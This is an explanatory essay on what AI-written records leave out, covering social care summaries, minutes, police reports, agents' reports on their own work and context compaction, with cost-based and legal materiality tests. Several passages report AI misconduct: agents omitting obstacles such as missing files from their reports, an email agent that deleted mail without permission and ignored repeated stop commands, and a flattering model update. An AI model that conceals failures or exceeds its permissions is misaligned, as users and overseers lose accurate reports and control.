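No published study appears to measure omissions in summaries before and after training on human preferences. Song and colleagues used feedback from language models that had the source, so their results don't show what happens when people judge without it. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) found that training on human-labelled comparisons sometimes made summaries less factual, but that finding concerns false statements, not omissions. The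 scribe audits tested finished products, so they can't isolate the effect of preference training either. A fact missing from a note could have been lost in speech recognition, cut because of the vendor's prompt, or dropped through a habit the model acquired in training.

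## How does the problem change outside medicine?

Social workers, council staff and police officers now use software similar to the AI scribes doctors use, and AI agents write reports on work that nobody watched them do. The people who rely on these records often have less guidance than clinicians on what the records should contain, and some have less chance of finding out what is missing.

### Social care records

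Councils use social care records to decide how much help a person gets and how soon. The files can span decades, so few staff have time to read one in full. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) cites a review of cases in which people came to avoidable harm because workers didn't know about important details in the records. A summary could prevent such harm only if it includes those details.

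Some people read a document long after it was written. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from the Scottish children's care centre CELCIS, Stephen Morgan said that adults come back and ask to see their files. Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, calls the file a record of somebody's life as well as a social work record. Those adults may value details that a care manager would readily cut.

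Morgan says the code of conduct for Scottish social services staff requires accurate and transparent records, but that requirement leaves open how detailed the records should be. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes tools that summarise assessment meetings into standardised templates. A template sets the headings, but the software still has to select what goes under them.

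Rickman tested whether that choice depends on the person's gender. The study used descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council's records. Llama 3, a model from Meta, rewrote each description with the gender changed, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became a Mr Smith of the same age and condition. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences didn't match in number and length, and descriptions where the change would make no sense, such as those mentioning a history of mastectomy.

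Four models then summarised both versions at six different length limits. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two, BART and T5, from 2019. Because the paired descriptions differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the models. Rickman counted how often the summaries used words from lists of terms on each theme:

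| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms for men and 8% more mental health terms. Llama 3 showed no significant difference. These are small gaps on average, but the gap in a single case could be large. Gemma's summary for one man listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary for a woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Another man had a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. The woman with the same notes was independent despite her limitations. (Rickman prints only a sentence or so from each summary, so some of the missing facts may have appeared elsewhere.)

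Gemma could have produced the same pattern by inventing illnesses for men, so Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original notes. This happened 18 times in nearly 1.6 million opportunities across all four models. The differences therefore came mainly from omissions in the summaries about women.

Many of these omissions would be hard to catch one at a time. "Health complications" is true and would probably score 1 on Lin and colleagues' coverage scale, so their formula wouldn't count it as an omission. A social worker checking Mrs Smith's summary has no summary for Mr Smith to compare it with. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Imogen Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK body that researches AI's effects on society, similarly writes that social workers may find persistent low-level gender bias harder to spot than directly inaccurate content.

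Longer summaries might not have helped. Rickman also scored the summaries for tone. Gemma's were more negative for men, and Rickman found no good evidence that this gap changed with the length limit. But tone is a crude measure of content, and Rickman doesn't report the same test for the health terms.

The study shows that a model can systematically play down one group's needs, but not that the tools councils use now do so. Both of the newer models were small and are now old, and the notes were all under 500 words and from one council. Rickman also cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3, in summaries based on Wikipedia. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, it isn't clear which models councils are using.

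### What social workers notice

The Ada Lovelace Institute's study relied on 39 interviews, most with social workers in England and Scotland who had used AI transcription tools. Many were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, and some thought the tools recorded things they would otherwise have forgotten.

They had also seen errors. According to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one tool reported suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. Wrong names had ended up on a child's file, as had somebody's talk about their cat, which had nothing to do with the conversation. (If it had been the child's cat, the adult that child became might have been glad to read about it.)

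Nearly all the examples in the magazine's account are of false or irrelevant text. That doesn't mean omissions were rare, because people can only describe the errors they noticed. Parker says some social workers spent a few minutes checking the output while others spent hours, and a check of a few minutes is unlikely to catch many omissions. Interviews also can't provide an error rate like those auditors have calculated for clinical notes.

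Another complaint was that the documents sounded "very academic and very formal" and less centred on the person. A summary can include every fact about a frightened teenager but leave out her own words. A care manager may find that acceptable for the sake of a shorter document, but if the teenager asks for her file at 30, that omission could matter to her more than any other.

Morgan's description of his council's tool as a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in understates what it does. He says it also produces a list of actions from a supervision meeting, so it has to decide which remarks were actions, something a typist doesn't do.

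### Minutes

Most people who rely on minutes either have to carry out a decision or later want to know who made it. Minutes conventionally record what a meeting decided and who will do what, and leave out most of the discussion, so an hour of talk can properly become half a page. Some bodies want more, such as the reasons for a decision or the names of those who disagreed, but a summary with far too little detail for a consultation note might still be good minutes.

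The convention makes it easier to choose what to omit, but it doesn't settle the choice. Suppose a housing committee approves a contract on condition that a fire survey is done first, and the condition was raised ten minutes before the vote. A summariser that treats everything before the vote as discussion will write "contract approved". The minutes will follow the usual form but be wrong about the most important thing, which is what the committee decided.

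Software also has to work out what a meeting decided, since people often settle things by saying "fine, let's do that". Morgan explains that in supervision meetings, a social worker and a senior colleague used to stop and write down each action they agreed on. Some staff said that manual recording took up 30% to 40% of the time in complex meetings, and Morgan is glad to have that time back. But the pause also let both people agree on the wording while they still remembered what they meant, and they lose that check unless they read the AI's list together afterwards.

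Public bodies are quickly adopting AI tools that write minutes. The UK government has built one called Minute for local authorities (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*). Researchers have studied AI-written minutes much less than clinical notes, so it is not yet clear how often the minutes omit a condition or an objection.

### Police reports

Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges rely on police reports, often long before anyone testifies. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warned that police narratives too often "become the default truth". Software can now draft those narratives from body-camera footage or an officer's dictation.

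California regulates such reports under a bill, SB 524, that became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). It added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code, the text of which is on FindLaw. The section requires each police agency to do the following when an officer uses AI to write a report:

- Name the AI program in the report and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
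- Have the officer who prepared the report sign it, to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct".
- Keep the first draft, meaning the initial text that the AI produced alone, for as long as the agency keeps the official report.
- Keep an audit trail for the same period that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage it drew on.

This is close to the opposite of NHS England's advice that a practice could delete the recording and transcript after a clinician signs the summary. The digital rights group EFF, which supported the bill, says the first draft lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts were written by the officer and which by the computer. They can also see what the officer took out. If the AI draft mentions that a suspect had his hands up and the signed report doesn't, a defence lawyer who obtains both can ask why.

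The draft is much less useful for finding what the AI itself left out. If neither the draft nor the final report mentions the raised hands, comparing them won't reveal the omission, and the lawyer needs the footage. The section requires the agency to keep a note of which footage the AI used, but not to keep the footage for as long as the report. Other rules determine how long the footage is kept. When the AI works from an officer's dictation, the officer chooses what to mention before any draft exists.

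The officer's signature doesn't cover omissions either. An officer can honestly verify that every fact in a report is true and correct even when the report leaves out a fact that would have helped the defendant. Section 13663 covers the source of the text in detail but barely addresses what a complete report should contain.

### What agents report about their own work

An AI agent's final message may be the only thing the user reads, but no profession has spent decades debating what it should include. Any convention that exists comes from the developer's instructions and the habits the model acquired in training.

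Suppose someone asks an agent to update a sales report from four regional files, and one of the files is missing. The agent uses the other three and writes, "I've updated the sales report with the latest regional figures." That sentence is arguably true. The user forwards the report to her manager, who sees that sales have apparently fallen by a quarter and doesn't know that one region is missing.

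OpenAI has found omissions of this kind in its own models. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

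The large improvement from an instruction suggests that the models can often recognise and report an obstacle, but don't always do so unprompted. One possible cause is how developers grade work in training. If a grader reads only the final message, an agent that reports a missing file may score worse than one that doesn't mention it. In its announcement, OpenAI also advertises that the new models use fewer output tokens, but the test results don't link the omissions to this reduction, and some of it could come from shorter reasoning.

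OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the same models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". "Deception" is a strong word, but it may be right when a model has noted the problem in its reasoning and then left it out of its report. The user with the sales figures faces the same consequences whether the agent concealed the missing file or just didn't think it worth mentioning.

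### When an agent summarises for itself

Agents also write records that only they will read. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Every file an agent opens and every program it runs adds text to that window. When the window is nearly full, many agents use context compaction. A model summarizes the history so far, the software removes that history, and the agent continues from the summary alone.

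An agent might do better with a shorter history even when it has unlimited room. *GenericAgent* (2026) explains that models have more trouble retrieving information from the middle of a long text than from its beginning or end, and that irrelevant material competes for their attention. It describes the problem as balancing conciseness against completeness, which means explicitly including everything needed for the current decision. Doctors face nearly the same trade-off, because they can miss a drug allergy on the fourth page of a bloated note.

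Leaving out the wrong information can disrupt an agent's work. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent whose context is badly managed may forget its goal, repeat finished steps, or overlook information it looked up only a couple of steps before.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, shows that repeatedly rewriting an agent's notes can make it perform worse. The agents in the study keep notes on what they have learned and use them in later tasks. In one common method, a model rewrites all the notes at every step. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, the model at one point compressed a large set of notes into a much shorter and less informative summary, and the agent's performance fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They also describe a "brevity bias", the tendency of prompt-optimisation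 methods to drift towards short, generic text. Their own method lets detailed notes accumulate.

Those notes carried lessons from one task to the next, whereas compaction usually summarises the history of a single task, so the results may not apply exactly. But the risk of losing a fact grows with the number of summaries. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, and the chances are independent, the fact has about a 60% chance of surviving ten summaries (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In practice the chances probably aren't independent, since a fact that looks important to the model once will probably look important again, while one that looks unimportant may be left out of the first summary.

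Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, believes this happened to one of her instructions. She had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in her account, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the agent "lost my original instruction". It began clearing out old emails and kept going even though Yue told it to stop several times in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW".

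The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue herself. It may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when another user suggested she had left standing instructions telling the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured that part out. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

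Still, a summary of work in progress could easily leave out an instruction to wait. Nothing had happened because of it, so it would look unimportant next to a long list of emails. Discharge summaries leave out stable chronic conditions in a similar way.

### Sources, corrections and motives

Three differences between these records affect how much harm an omission can do.

| Record | Does the source survive? | Can the person it describes correct it? | Could the writer benefit from a gap? |
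|---|---|---|---|
| Social care record | Older case notes usually do; recordings may not | Only after seeing it, perhaps decades later | Sometimes, if it would show poor practice |
| Minutes | Only if someone keeps a recording | Usually, if they were at the meeting | Sometimes, if the writer wants a dispute forgotten |
| Police report in California | The AI's first draft must; footage depends on other rules | No, but a defendant can dispute it in court | Yes, if the officer's own conduct is in question |
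| Agent's report on its work | Often, in a log that few users read | The report mostly describes the agent itself, so the user has to check it | Training may reward leaving out a failure |

Missing facts are often easiest to correct in meeting minutes, because several people who remember the meeting will read them. Mrs Smith, however, may never see the summary that describes her delirium only as "health complications", and if she has dementia she may be unable to correct it.

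When a writer has a motive to leave something out, the source matters more because the writer's signature or assurance is harder to trust. That is a good reason for California to treat police drafts more strictly than NHS England treats consultation transcripts, although a doctor facing a complaint can have a motive too. An agent's log could serve the same purpose as the police draft if somebody reads it. Asking the agent about its earlier work is less reliable, because after compaction it may have only its own summary of that work.

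## How should an assistant decide what to leave out?

Professional standards mostly ask writers to include what is relevant, which doesn't help an assistant much with a borderline fact. Comparing expected costs gives a more definite answer. The rule below is an illustration, not an established standard, and its numbers are invented. An assistant should include a fact when

$$p \times L \times (1 - r) > c$$

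Here *p* is the chance that a later reader needs the fact, and *L* is the loss if that reader can't find it anywhere. *r* is the chance that the reader finds it outside the record, and *c* is the total effort of reading the fact in the record. *L* and *c* need a common unit, such as minutes of readers' time. If colleagues read a note 20 times in all and each fact takes five seconds to read, each fact adds 100 seconds of reading, or about 1.7 minutes.

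| Fact | *p* | *L* (minutes) | *r* | Value of including it (minutes) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 150 | Include |
| Symptom the patient denied | 0.02 | 500 | 0 | 10 | Include |
| Holiday anecdote | 0.001 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | Omit |
| Penicillin allergy, also in a field every reader sees | 0.05 | 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.5 | May omit |

A loss of 10,000 minutes is about four working weeks, and 500 minutes is about one working day, perhaps spent on tests that recording the denied symptom would have made unnecessary. That symptom is a pertinent negative, and its *r* is 0 because nobody else wrote it down.

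The estimates can be quite wrong without changing these decisions. The allergy in the first row would still belong in the note if it were worth 90 times less, and the anecdote would have to be worth over 160 times more to be included. The denied symptom has a smaller margin for error. If the note were read 200 times instead of 20, each fact would take up about 17 minutes of reading time in total, and the symptom would no longer be worth including.

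### When the allergy field is empty

The last row of the table assumes the assistant is right about the field. If the field is empty and the allergy isn't recorded anywhere else, then *r* is 0. Including the allergy would have been worth 500 minutes, a thousand times the assistant's estimate, while leaving it out saved readers 1.7 minutes.

Leaving out the allergy is a mistake even if there is only a small risk that the field is empty. If a fraction *q* of these fields are wrongly empty, including the allergy is worth 500*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) minutes. That exceeds the time spent reading it once *q* is above about 0.0023, or one field in 430. Few hospitals are likely to know their error rate that precisely, so an assistant that can't see the field should repeat the allergy. An assistant that can see the field should check it before leaving the allergy out, though the note may still be sent to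 another hospital without the field.

Leaving a field blank can also be worse than omitting it. A doctor may ask about allergies if the record has no section for them, but may assume the patient has none if the section is blank.

### Costs that the rule misses

Each added fact takes time to read and makes other facts easier to miss. If one more sentence makes a reader 1% more likely to overlook the penicillin allergy in the first row, that loses 1.5 minutes on average, almost as much as the total time everyone spends reading the sentence.

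The rule also has the assistant score each fact separately. Breathlessness on the stairs and swollen ankles might each be minor alone, but a patient who has both may have heart failure. An assistant following the rule could leave out both.

Finally, the rule adds up harms to different people. Colleagues lose reading time, while the patient has the allergic reaction. A deployer can set *L* high to reflect that, but this is a moral judgment that data on reading speed can't settle.

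### Materiality in company accounts

Accountants have a developed version of this test. Under the international definition in the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements*, information is material if one could reasonably expect that omitting, misstating or obscuring it would affect what investors, lenders and other creditors decide based on the accounts.

The IASB, which sets these standards, added "obscuring" to the definition in October 2018, as its *Definition of Material Feedback Statement* explains. One of its reasons, which New Zealand's XRB reproduces, was that the old definition covered information a company couldn't leave out but ignored the effect of including immaterial information. The old definition also counted information as material if it "could" influence users, and almost anything could influence somebody. Under the new definition, an accountant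 who buries an important fact in trivia is at fault in much the same way as one who omits it, and a writer of bloated clinical notes would fail the same test.

Several details of the accounting guidance would suit an assistant. A company can leave out an immaterial item even if a standard lists it as a minimum requirement, and it must consider adding unlisted items that readers need. The absence of a risk can also be material. In one example, a bank holds almost no debt from a country in financial crisis, while its competitors hold a lot. The bank has to disclose this because investors can use it to judge how well the managers have protected the bank's money.

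Under the guidance, a company whose readers have different needs works out the common needs of investors, then those of lenders and other creditors, and covers them all in its accounts. The accounts don't have to satisfy one investor's special interest, but they can't leave out a common need just because only one group has it. A discharge summary written this way would include what GPs commonly need and what pharmacists commonly need, even when the other group has no use for it.

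A company generally can't call information immaterial on the grounds that it would be expensive to produce. Under the expected-cost rule, an assistant likewise counts readers' time but not the expense of generating the text.

The two approaches disagree about *r*. A company that has already explained a takeover in a press release must still explain it in the accounts if it is material, because the accounts have to be comprehensive. Under the expected-cost rule, the press release would be some reason to leave the explanation out. The accounting approach is safer when the writer can't tell which other documents a reader will have, as with most clinical notes. But accountants can assume that their readers will study the accounts diligently, and a doctor with four minutes before an appointment can't study a note that way. An assistant that applied the accounting approach strictly would probably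 write notes that are too long.

Public bodies also need to include facts that bear on their accountability. The definition from IPSASB (2025), which sets accounting standards for the public sector, covers information that could influence how a body accounts for itself. This applies to police and social care records. A police report should record a suspect's raised hands because this helps a court judge the officer's conduct, whether or not anyone needs the fact to make a practical decision. The value of including such a fact is hard to measure in minutes.

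### Half-truths

A record can also mislead when everything in it is true. American securities law distinguishes this from simply leaving something out, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied that distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. An international rule was going to cap sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie's public offering documents didn't discuss the rule. When the company announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its share price fell about 41%, and investors sued.

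The Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule. They must point to a half-truth, a statement that the missing fact makes misleading. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, but telling them only that he had dessert is a half-truth.

Minutes that record "contract approved" without the condition about the fire survey are a half-truth. So is the agent's message about the sales report, because it didn't mention the missing file. The knee note that leaves out breathlessness is closer to a pure omission, but adding that the patient was "otherwise well" would make it a half-truth.

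Half-truths should be easier for an assistant to find than pure omissions, because it can start from its own draft. For each sentence, it can look in the source for a condition, exception or doubt that would change what a reader concludes. Checking only that the source supports the sentence isn't enough. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a fully supported summary can still leave out a decision, qualification, quantity or condition.

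Avoiding half-truths is too low a standard for most records, though. The Court was interpreting a rule against fraud, and it noted that a different law makes companies liable if they leave required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file before selling shares to the public. A discharge summary with mandatory contents is more like that document.

The investors also argued that because companies must disclose known trends, a reader will take silence to mean there are none. The Court rejected this as a reading of Rule 10b-5(b), but it fairly describes how people read records. A GP who sees no medication changes listed in a discharge summary may well conclude that the hospital made none.

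### What readers infer from silence

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) explained why people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, two of which concern quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.

In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less specific than the question requires, so the listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. Readers may infer the same from a vague record. When Gemma reduced a woman's illnesses to "subsequent health complications", a reader could reasonably have assumed that nobody knew what they were.

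Grice was less sure about the maxim against saying too much. He thought too much information might only waste time, but it could also confuse people or mislead them into looking for a point that isn't there. If a note on a sore toe includes a normal heart examination, the next doctor may wonder what the first one suspected.

He also distinguished between quietly breaking a maxim, which can mislead, and openly refusing to follow it, as when somebody says they can't tell you any more. The writer of a record can be similarly open by stating that it has a gap. The reader still lacks the fact but no longer assumes that there was nothing to record.

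### Completeness first or brevity first?

One argument for completeness is that a writer seldom knows how readers will use a record. Grice compared information to money because the giver often doesn't know what the recipient will do with it. He thought a speaker should include a detail if it would probably help the listener answer many further questions. The GP who saw the patient about her knee wasn't thinking about heart tests before an operation, but somebody eventually had to think about them.

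Leaving out a fact is also harder to correct than including too much. A later writer can shorten a record that is too long, but nobody can restore a missing fact after the practice has deleted the recording and everyone has forgotten the conversation.

However, a fact helps only the readers who notice it, and the expected-cost rule assumes that they notice every fact in the record. Suppose that 95% of the readers who need the penicillin allergy notice it on the first page, but only 30% would notice it on the fourth. Moving it to the fourth page lowers its value from about 143 minutes to 45. That loss is about as large as the combined value of ten denied symptoms, so a writer who puts three pages of minor facts before the allergy may do more harm than good.

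In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed both concerns. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this was too broad and would lead managers afraid of liability to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. But when a fact's importance was in doubt, the Court favoured the shareholders, partly because the managers controlled what went into the document. An assistant could likewise cut clearly minor facts but keep those of uncertain importance that protect the patient.

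An assistant shouldn't cut a fact for brevity just because the fact is uncertain. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that news of early merger talks could mislead investors because the talks might collapse. It quoted a lower court's remark that this argument "assumes that investors are nitwits". The Court said that materiality depended on both the probability of the merger and its magnitude, much like *p* × *L*. Being bought out is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so the talks may matter even when they will probably fail. A doctor's suspicion of a blood clot can belong in a note for the same reason.

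NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* raises two problems with multiplying probability by magnitude. The formula sets no threshold for materiality, and people judging an old decision may overestimate how likely the event was because they know it happened. The expected-cost rule has a threshold, the effort of reading, but it is just as vulnerable to hindsight. After a patient has a heart attack, almost anyone would say the breathlessness obviously belonged in the note.

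### Layered documents

A layered document avoids part of the conflict between brevity and completeness. It has a short account at the top and full detail below, with links to the source. Company accounts are similar, with the main statements first and the notes after them. The Stanford discharge summaries linked each statement to the clinical note it came from, and the doctors in California asked for a to-do list at the top of the discharge summary.

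Layering lowers the cost of including minor facts. If only two of the 20 readings extend to the lower part, a fact there costs ten seconds of reading in total instead of 100. But readers who need the fact may not look for it. Suppose that half of them do. If *V* is the value of a fact at the top, moving it down loses *V*/2 and saves 1.5 minutes, which gives three outcomes:

- A fact worth more than 3 minutes belongs at the top.
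- A fact worth between about 0.3 and 3 minutes belongs in the detail below.
- A fact worth less than about 0.3 minutes doesn't belong in the document.

The denied symptom stays at the top and the holiday anecdote is still left out. The allergy already in another field, worth 0.5, moves to the lower part instead of being cut, so half the readers who need it would still find it if that field turned out to be empty.

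These limits depend heavily on how many readers look in the lower part of the document. If 90% of those who need a fact find it there, anything worth less than 15 minutes can move down, including the denied symptom. If only 10% find it, almost nothing important can be moved. A deployer can measure how often people open the lower part, but not how many of those who didn't open it needed to.

Layering fails most clearly when readers don't know there is something to look for. The hospital doctor assessing the patient for knee surgery has no reason to open the detailed account of a GP visit about a knee, so the breathlessness has to appear at the top, even if the rest of what the patient said about it goes below.

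Moving details to an appendix can leave a half-truth in the main text. If the top of the minutes says "contract approved" but the approval depends on a fire survey mentioned only in an appendix, someone may sign the contract without seeing that condition. The condition has to be in the same sentence as the approval. A writer can also split one subject between too many places, such as by putting a new medication dose at the top, the reason for it on page three and the stop date in an appendix. IFRS Community's *Materiality in IFRS Standards and Financial Reporting* lists scattering information about a material item as one way to obscure it.

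The layers can also get separated. A doctor may paste only the top layer into a referral, or an agent may compact its history and keep only the summary. A link to a transcript stops working when the practice deletes the transcript, so the hospital doctor can't use a link four months later that the signer might have used on the day of the visit.

Somebody also has to check the detail. A signer who skims a one-page note is unlikely to read the four pages beneath it carefully, so mistakes there may go unnoticed until a reader needs those pages.

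### How an assistant can apply this

An assistant should be very reluctant to cut negations, conditions and expressions of doubt. At 240 words a minute, a word takes a quarter of a second to read, or five seconds over 20 readings. Dropping "null" from "null demyelination" would save those five seconds but reverse the diagnosis. Cutting "probable" or "if the scan is clear" would also save little time, and would present a guess as a fact or a conditional plan as a firm one.

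Before drafting, the assistant should ask who will read the document and what they will use it for. The answers affect *p*, *r* and the number of readings. An AI scribe often can't stop a consultation to ask, but its deployer can name the main groups of readers in its instructions. If nobody has, it is safest to assume the reader wasn't there and has no other documents.

The assistant shouldn't assume that it will drop the least important facts first when asked for a shorter document. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, research papers and meetings in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They inferred each model's priorities from which questions a reader could still answer using the shorter summaries. These priorities were almost identical from one run to the next, but they correlated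 only weakly with the model's own importance ratings (0.33 on average) and with experts' ratings (0.24).

In the medical abstracts, for example, three physicians all rated the significant statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance. Models rated them 4, but their summaries gave them the prominence expected for a rating of 2.5. Experts also disagreed with each other, especially about astrophysics papers, so their ratings aren't a perfect standard. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) cites newer work in which further training changed how prominent different topics were in a model's output. Current models may therefore choose differently, and perhaps better.

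Because what models kept differed from what they rated as important, the assistant can list the facts readers need before drafting, then check the draft for each one. A system like the one Lin and colleagues built, which learns salience from past summaries, could help make the list, but it estimates what clinicians usually include, not how serious an omission would be.

If the assistant knowingly leaves out something a reader might expect, it should say what and why. In a sales report, "The northern region's file was missing, so these totals cover three regions" is more useful to the manager than a general warning that some information may be incomplete. A warning that appears on every document gives readers no reason to act differently. In a clinical note, the next doctor would respond differently to "allergies not discussed" than to "patient reports no allergies."

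An assistant can only report the omissions it recognises. If it dismissed a patient's breathlessness as small talk, it won't report leaving it out. When it does recognise a doubtful fact, naming the gap may take as many words as including the fact, so it might as well include it: "Also mentioned breathlessness on the stairs; not assessed today." The assistant also shouldn't announce every omission. If a patient asks her doctor to keep something out of a letter that her family will see, a note that something was omitted at her request could reveal that she is keeping something from them.

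Length limits need the same openness. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) reports the effects of giving a model a target length. An automatic judge found that requested information was missing from 22.9% of responses written with a target and 12.6% of ordinary ones. But the judge often disagreed with manual assessments, and a manual check of 24 of the shorter responses found none incomplete, so it is unclear how much requested information the method leaves out. A single target can also shorten some responses while padding others. In one category where ordinary responses were already brief, the target made them 42% longer.

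Suppose a template has room for 20 facts and the 21st is the denied symptom, worth 10 minutes. Leaving it out saves 1.7 minutes of reading but loses the 10 minutes the fact is worth. If the limit is flexible, the assistant should exceed it. If the limit is fixed, the assistant should tell the signer which fact didn't fit, outside the record if necessary, so that the signer can cut something less important or send the fact separately.

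## Who sets the standard for what may be left out?

An assistant seldom decides alone what to leave out. The company that trained the model sets its default behaviour, a vendor or hospital adds a prompt and a template, and professional bodies and regulators set duties for the person who signs the record. A clinician may then add her own instruction. These rules can conflict, and the doctors and patients who depend on the record usually have no part in writing them.

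### OpenAI's rules on length

The Model Spec, in its 27 October 2025 edition, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and gives reasons for both longer and shorter answers (OpenAI, 2025). A model should be thorough, take on tedious work without complaint, and produce something the user can use immediately, such as a complete email. But it should also stay within hard limits on output and avoid redundant text, which wastes users' time and the money of businesses that pay by the token.

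None of these reasons concerns people who read the text later without having seen the conversation. In a related rule, OpenAI told its models not to repeat information they had already given the user. That saves time in a chat but could do harm in a record. If an assistant has already reminded a doctor about a patient's allergy, the note still has to mention it.

The Spec also gives an example of unacceptable shortening. A user asks a model to rename the variables in a Python file that is longer than the model's output limit of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI wants the model to explain the limit, return the first part and offer to continue. It marks as a violation an answer that abbreviates parts of the file for the user to fill in. That answer admits the abbreviation, but the user still doesn't get the whole file they asked for.

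A discharge summary is abridged by design, so we can't tell from this example which facts it may omit. But when a template is too small, an assistant could similarly offer the remaining facts as a second entry.

OpenAI's Model Spec makes its length rule a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule it contains, which context alone can override. Its honesty rule is a stronger default that only an explicit instruction can override. Under that rule, models should not mislead users, developers or third parties, including by deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth".

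The rule is hard to apply to records because it forbids misleading third parties but defines withholding only in terms of what the user understands. If a doctor heard the patient describe an allergy, a note that omits it withholds nothing from that doctor. But the next doctor to read the note is a third party who doesn't know about the allergy, and the rule protects him only if it is read broadly. However the rule is read, a model that omits a fact after mistaking it for small talk hasn't withheld it deliberately.

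### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and that style will adapt to what people prefer. The advice on length was style guidance, so it may well be among the rules OpenAI dropped.

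It makes sense for an assistant to adapt to a user's preference for brevity in a chat, where the person who asks for a short answer also reads it. When someone prefers to keep a record short, the omissions mostly affect other people.

Other parts of the revision could help those people. OpenAI's description of "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, following professional norms and doing work people can rely on. An assistant that followed professional norms would include allergies in a UK discharge summary, because the PRSB's standard makes them mandatory.

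New rules on context also affect what a model should leave out. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. If a doctor asks for a very short note on a busy Friday, the model therefore shouldn't assume the doctor wants the same on Monday.

The model also has to consider the audience. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and a message it later drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. But a request for an X-ray of the same woman should mention the pregnancy. Any list of facts to include or leave out therefore has to specify who will read the document.

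Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares two versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A deployer who wants to know whether a document can leave out an allergy to meet a length limit would have the same complaint about the 2025 edition.

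### How far a deployer can rely on a developer's default

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, even though the Spec discouraged this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users could likewise give a short note a thumbs-up without knowing what it left out.

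Developers also change default lengths often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that produced fewer overly long responses, both in ChatGPT and in the version businesses build on. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. That version was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

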